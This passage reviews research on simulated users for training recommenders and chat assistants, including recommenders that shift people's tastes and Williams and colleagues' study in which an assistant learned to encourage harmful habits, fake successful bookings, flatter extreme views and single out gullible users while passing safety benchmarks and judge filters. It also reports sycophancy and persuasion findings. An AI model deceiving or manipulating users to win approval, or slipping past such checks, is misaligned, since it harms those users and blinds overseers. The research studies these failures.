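Huang and colleagues trained one policy with SOFA and another with the same simulator without the correction. They then tested both policies with a third simulator, built from ratings that people had given to randomly chosen items. They made this comparison on the Yahoo song ratings and on a smaller set of coat ratings from 290 people.

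During training, the policy that used the uncorrected simulator collected more clicks, because its simulated users liked more things. In most of the tests, however, the policy trained with SOFA did better. The exception was a test limited to songs each user had actually rated, where the policies scored about the same. As in the *LOGIGEN* experiment, a developer who relied on the training reward would have picked the wrong policy.

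The correction raised the accuracy of the simulator's click predictions from 76.1% to 88.9% for songs but lowered it from 83.0% to 82.7% for coats. The recommender trained with the corrected simulator still did better on coats, so accuracy at predicting single clicks is an unreliable guide to which simulator will train the better recommender.

The correction can also make policies worse. On artificial data where the researchers could vary the selection bias, SOFA produced better policies when the bias was strong. When it was weak, SOFA's policies did worse over ten turns, probably because the weights added more error than they removed.

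None of these tests involved live users. People supplied the ratings behind the test simulator, but nobody saw the policies' recommendations.

A later study, *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2022), used SOFA to recheck another team's finding that recommenders work best when they summarize a user's history with attention, a method that learns which past items matter most. Attention still worked best on the song data, even with a different learning algorithm and more methods in the comparison, but averaging the past items worked better on the coat data. The study did not retest whether SOFA's correction improves policies, but it shows that the best design with one set of simulated users may not be the best with another.

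### Virtual Taobao: a test on live customers

Taobao is a large Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. When a customer searches, its search engine ranks the matching products. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a ranking policy with simulated shoppers and then tried it on real ones.

The researchers first showed some real customers rankings from a random policy, which produced about 400 million records. These records had less selection bias than a log from a well-tuned search engine would have had, though customers still chose what to search for.

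Their method for learning the simulated shoppers had two stages:

1. One network generates customers and their search requests, while another tries to tell them from real ones. Left alone, the generator mostly produced the commonest kinds of customer. The researchers therefore also rewarded it for variety and for matching the real proportions of customer types.
2. A simulated shopper sees a page of results and can buy, turn the page or leave. It earns reward when another network can't tell its behavior from that of real shoppers. A simulated search engine learns alongside it, which should help the shopper to respond sensibly to rankings from a new policy.

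The policy that trained with these shoppers earned 1 point for each purchase. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily produce a policy that sold well in the simulation and badly on the real site. The simulated shoppers were most reliable when the new policy resembled the old one, so the researchers cut the reward for unusual actions:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

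Here r is the original reward and a is the action, the list of numbers the policy uses to rank products. The magnitude ‖a‖ was small for most recorded actions. With the paper's settings, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the penalty divides the reward for an action of magnitude 0.51 by 1.5. The policy can still choose such an action, but only if the simulated gain outweighs the penalty.

On the live site, the policy trained with this penalty always sold more than one trained without it. This is unusually direct evidence that a policy can exploit simulated customers and that a simple limit helps. But by keeping the policy close to past behavior, the limit also restricts how much the policy can improve on that behavior.

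Shi's team also compared the policy with two others trained directly on the log to imitate rankings that led to purchases. Customers bought something on 10.1% of result pages with the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% with the others, and revenue rose by more than 2%. The site could compare only two policies at a time, so these figures come from separate experiments.

The live tests show that practice with simulated shoppers can beat learning straight from a log. They don't show how realistic the shoppers had to be, because no policy trained with cruder shoppers went live. The researchers compared their shoppers with behavior clones only in simulation, training policies on one day's data and testing them in simulators built from later data. After a month, the policy trained with clones did worse than random ranking, while the one trained with the researchers' shoppers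 declined less.

### When recommendations change what people want

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes Virtual Taobao because the policy's actions don't affect what the user does in the next round. SOFA's simulated users also have fixed tastes, since their ratings never change. A recommender trained on users like these cannot learn that it is changing what people want.

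Suppose a recommender shows each person one item a week for 20 weeks, and people click on half the items in a varied feed. If the feed covers a single topic, they click on 40% of the items for the first five weeks, then acquire a taste for the topic and click on 80%.

| Feed | Clicks expected with fixed tastes | Clicks expected with changing tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 10 | 10 |
| Single topic | 8 | 14 |

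A recommender trained on simulated users with fixed tastes learns to offer a varied feed, but one trained on more realistic users, whose tastes can change, learns to change those tastes. The added realism makes the recommender more manipulative in this case because its reward counts only clicks. A recommender trained on fixed tastes can still narrow real people's interests by accident, and its developers would not see this in simulation. In a model from Facebook (2021), interests narrow because users come to like the recommendations that already suit them a little more and the others a little less.

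*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simulated user whose tastes can change. A network trained on past recommendations and choices predicts what a person will prefer next. Developers can use it to simulate how people's preferences would change under a new recommender.

The researchers tested this with a second set of simulated users, whose tastes they could observe directly. These users drifted toward preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers designed the simulation this way so that a recommender would gain by steering users toward those tastes.

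The researchers compared recommenders that maximized immediate engagement with ones that used reinforcement learning to maximize it over time. They scored each recommender's choices by users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Some recommenders trained only on the score for current tastes, while the "penalized" ones trained on all three scores.

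| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so that they liked what it showed them. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The recommender that optimized only immediate engagement shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Training on all three scores made both recommenders' choices suit users' original tastes better. It lowered the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but slightly raised the other's. The recommenders trained on all three scores also had higher totals,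 as expected, because they were trained to maximize that total.

These recommenders trained directly with the users whose tastes the researchers could observe, which would be impossible with people. When the long-term recommenders trained with the learned user model instead, the penalized one scored a total of 15.52 with the original users, nearly as much as before, while the unpenalized one scored only 3.36. The learned model's estimate for the unpenalized recommender, which steered users, was 7.17, more than twice the true total. The model still ranked that recommender well below the penalized one, so it was accurate enough to show which was safer.

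Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's tastes may change in more complicated ways, and that their method needs an accurate account of how preferences lead to choices. Deciding which changes are unwanted is also difficult. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from both their original tastes and the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, so the penalty would apply even if they welcome the change.

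Developers can look for some of these effects without a realistic simulated user. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern et al., 2020) uses deliberately simple ones, such as a user who always accepts the top recommendation. This user has no preferences, so if popular items gradually take over its feed, the recommender must be the cause. The same approach can reveal bad experiences among unusual users that an average would hide. Simple users work well for these checks, but they can't show how often real people would have the same experiences.

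### Language-model users who give away the answer

A conversational recommender asks people what they want and makes suggestions. Researchers often test one by having a language model play a user looking for a particular film. Because the model's prompt names the film, the simulated user may reveal the title to the recommender.

*How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) examined iEvaLM, a well-known simulated user of this kind. Each test started from a recorded conversation between people and continued for up to five turns. In some tests the right film was leaked to the recommender, either because the simulated user named it or because the recorded conversation had already mentioned it. The table shows how often four recommenders had the right film among their top ten suggestions on ReDial, a collection of conversations about films, before and after the researchers removed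 successes that followed a leak.

| Recommender | With leaks | Without leaked successes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.9% | 27.1% |
| UniCRS | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| KBRD | 22.9% | 14.3% |
| BARCOR | 19.0% | 18.7% |

The leaks inflated most of the scores and changed the ranking, with BARCOR overtaking KBRD. The scores without leaks may be somewhat too low, because the researchers excluded conversations with leaks only when they were successful. Most of the successes also came on the first turn, before the simulated user had replied, so the test provided little evidence about whether a recommender could learn from a conversation.

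Like the overly forthcoming customers on τ-bench, a leak during training would give the recommender little reason to ask good questions.

*Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) notes that telling the model to keep the answer secret doesn't reliably work. Zhu and colleagues instead gave their simulated user only the film's attributes, such as its genre, until the recommender found the film. With this simulated user, excluding successes that involved leaked replies lowered ChatGPT's top-ten score by only 1%, compared with 28% under iEvaLM. Some later work, such as *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025), still puts the target item in the prompt.

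A simulated user that doesn't leak the answer may still be unrealistic. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) proposes five tests, covering abilities such as choosing items, expressing preferences and giving feedback, and finds that simulated users differ from real ones. Passing all five would not prove that a simulated user is realistic, because the tests leave out some things real users do, such as asking questions about a recommendation.

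*Concept* (2024) reports a more positive result. Two people checked conversations with its simulated user and found that the simulated user accepted a clearly unsuitable recommendation in only 7.44% of cases. This shows that it usually kept to its stated preferences, but real people may be less consistent.

Predicting what people do is hard. In *AlignUSER* (2026), GPT-4.1 playing a user chose the same action as the real person 21.5% of the time, and a model trained for the task did so 51.5% of the time. This may be partly because people respond to more than text, so *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) gives its simulated users a film website with images to explore.

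### Improving recommenders with language-model users

Developers have also begun to improve recommenders with language models that simulate users, despite Meshi and colleagues' warning that systems optimized for simulated users may fail with real ones. *Interplay* (2026) trains one model as the user and another as the recommender, then has them talk to each other. Neither has access to a target item, and the user model gets only a summary of its preferences, so the recommender has to use the conversation to find out what would suit the user.

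Another approach uses a language model to work out what a person is likely to enjoy and combines this with a statistical model to produce practice data for reinforcement learning. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions this work but takes a more cautious approach. Its system runs on the shopping service of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. It leaves the main recommender unchanged and adjusts only the rules applied afterwards, such as how many similar products can appear together.

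A language model reviews a list of products as a particular customer might, based on that customer's recent behavior, and reports problems such as three nearly identical pairs of shoes. A second model looks for the cause and suggests a remedy. The system can then propose a few kinds of change, such as a stricter similarity limit. Each change must pass a retest on the original problems, a replay of past traffic, a human review and a live experiment.

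In a one-month A/B test on real customers, the system raised orders by 0.71%, browsing depth by 0.34% and the variety of product categories that people clicked on by 0.48%. The test measured the whole system, including the human checks. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the system with a version that used a less realistic simulated customer. The language model also judged finished lists instead of acting as a practice partner, so the recommender couldn't learn to exploit it.

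## Simulated users whose approval can be won by manipulation

A recommender trained to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing what people want. A chat assistant trained on its users' ratings can raise those ratings more directly, by making users think well of it.

Most of the simulated partners described so far shaped the interaction but did not determine the reward, which came from sources such as a database check, separate judges or, in Minecraft, correctly placed blocks. When the simulated user's approval is the reward, an agent can raise its score by helping the user or by merely making the user feel helped, and training reinforces both.

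*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines feedback gaming as an agent winning good ratings by harmful means such as manipulation or deception. It calls users "gameable" if such means work on them.

### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation in which pleasing the user and helping the user come apart.

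| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | Play down the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

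A language model played the user and rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B played this role in three settings, and GPT-4o-mini played it in the advice setting, where Llama was not realistic enough. The models were very bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down when asked to, so the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the assistant more likely to reply as it had in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the thumbs-down ones. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the process repeated.

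The assistant was also a Llama-3-8B model, and its safety training made it behave well almost everywhere at the start. When every user was gameable, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the booking setting, even users who aren't gullible may thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist if they can't see that the tool has failed.

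### When only 2% of users are gameable

Realistically, not every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user. They had another language model write a background profile for each user, which the assistant could read. The profiles portrayed the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. They also gave the simulator different instructions for rating replies as each kind of user.

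Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers then used an equal mix of gameable and other users to test whether the assistant needed to be told who was gullible. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the assistant learned to use the color to tell them apart. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the assistant had to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, and mistakenly did so in 20% of those with the others, who would not have rewarded it.

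A simulator that modeled only an average user would hide this. Suppose all users rate honest advice 7, while gameable users rate flattery 9 and the rest rate it 3.

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Flatters everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Flatters only gameable users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

A simulated average user would rate flattery 3.12, lower than honesty, so an assistant trained with that user would learn to be honest, and its developers would conclude that training on ratings was safe. If they then trained it on ratings from the real mix of users, the policy that flatters only the gameable users would earn the highest reward. The average rating would rise by just 0.04, too little for anyone to notice. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable users.

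Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts) also failed to detect the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran them, the assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training.

Including the minority of users whose approval can be won by manipulation makes the simulation more realistic, but it also teaches the assistant to exploit them, because the reward is still approval. The added realism lets developers discover this problem before real users do.

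### Safety training and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the assistant looked safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini recognized most of the harmful conversations,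 yet the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language-model judges are still weak at detecting manipulation. The researchers gave 15 language models a business's instruction to promote the option each model would not normally recommend. Twelve used a customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to take that option. The researchers asked other language models to distinguish these replies from ordinary sales talk. Without special training, the judges averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse with kinds of vulnerability they had not seen in training.

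That study shows that many current models will treat people differently because of a single sentence about their troubles, so training on approval would not have to create that ability from scratch. The models were following instructions and had not been trained on customers' approval, so their behavior is not feedback gaming. One of the newest models tested, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the business's choice.

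### The objection that the users were gullible by design

Williams and colleagues made some users gullible, told the assistant which ones, and had the simulator reward harmful replies. An obvious objection is that the assistant found only what they had built into the simulation. Other details were artificial too. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting who took the risk had a good experience.

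The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it would. Their main reply is the 2% result, because their argument holds if even a few real people reward harmful responses. The favorite-color test answers part of the objection, since it shows the assistant doesn't need a profile that labels anyone gullible. But neither result shows how many real people are gameable, or how easily an assistant could recognize them.

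Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They expect ordinary users to be easier to manipulate than paid evaluators, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator and can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

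Records of real conversations provide some evidence about how common the conditions are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of several crises at once. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality.

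In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, the researchers looked for ones that might distort a person's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when people showed signs of having acted against their own values on the assistant's advice or judgments, often with regret. But it was above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't realize the beliefs were false.

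This supports the assumption that real users sometimes reward the wrong thing with their approval. It doesn't show that the assistant had learned to seek out such people. Nor is one in 300 an estimate of how many users are gameable, since a person in crisis may still reject flattery. People who choose to rate conversations may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings might partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant.

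### Real approval can teach the same fault

Unrealistic simulated users are not the only source of this problem, which can also arise when models are trained on real people's feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

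OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began a full rollback three days later. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI changed several things in the same update, and its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but an experiment at Meta comes closer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot, and used its predictions as part of the reward. They compared three assistants that differed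 only in the weight given to hearts, with at least a million real prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Both assistants trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them. The helpfulness scores came from another model trained on expert ratings, so they are less direct evidence than the hearts.

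The model that predicted hearts was quite accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which people sent hearts. Greater accuracy would not have removed the chatbot's incentive to say goodbye, because people send more hearts to messages that contain a goodbye.

Training on simulated approval can also make a model more persuasive to real people while rewarding falsehoods. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had 20 simulated customers choose between pairs of sales pitches, then trained language models on the winning pitches. One trained model beat its original version in 55.9% of simulated comparisons and 56.2% of 925 comparisons by real people. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose only slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%, but harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons across sales, election and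 social media tasks. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented feature could win them over.

### Asking for the rating after the consequences

The simulated customers might have chosen differently if they had first learned what the product was really like. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method around this idea, which they call hindsight simulation. When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. With hindsight simulation, the rating comes later:

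1. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
2. A separate model simulates the outcome, without relying on what the assistant promised.
3. The simulated user learns the outcome and then rates the assistant.

The simulated outcomes may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't improve them by making false promises, so it has less reason to make any.

In Liang and colleagues' main test, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products but the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $400 and the customer paid $500 for another suitable one, the score would be 0.8.

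When the assistant trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers, their satisfaction rose, but their decisions became worse than buying nothing. In one example, the assistant falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people, who rated the assistant after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

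| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. The large difference in people's decisions came from changing when the simulated user gave its rating, without making that user more like a person.

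The study covered only shopping from lists of products, with prepared replies and requirements that the researchers assigned. A television's 8K resolution is easy to simulate and check, but the consequences of advice about a relationship or a harmful habit may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues say that more complicated situations will need other forms of hindsight. Hindsight also helps only if the outcome reveals the mistake. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so asking them again later might not have changed their ratings.
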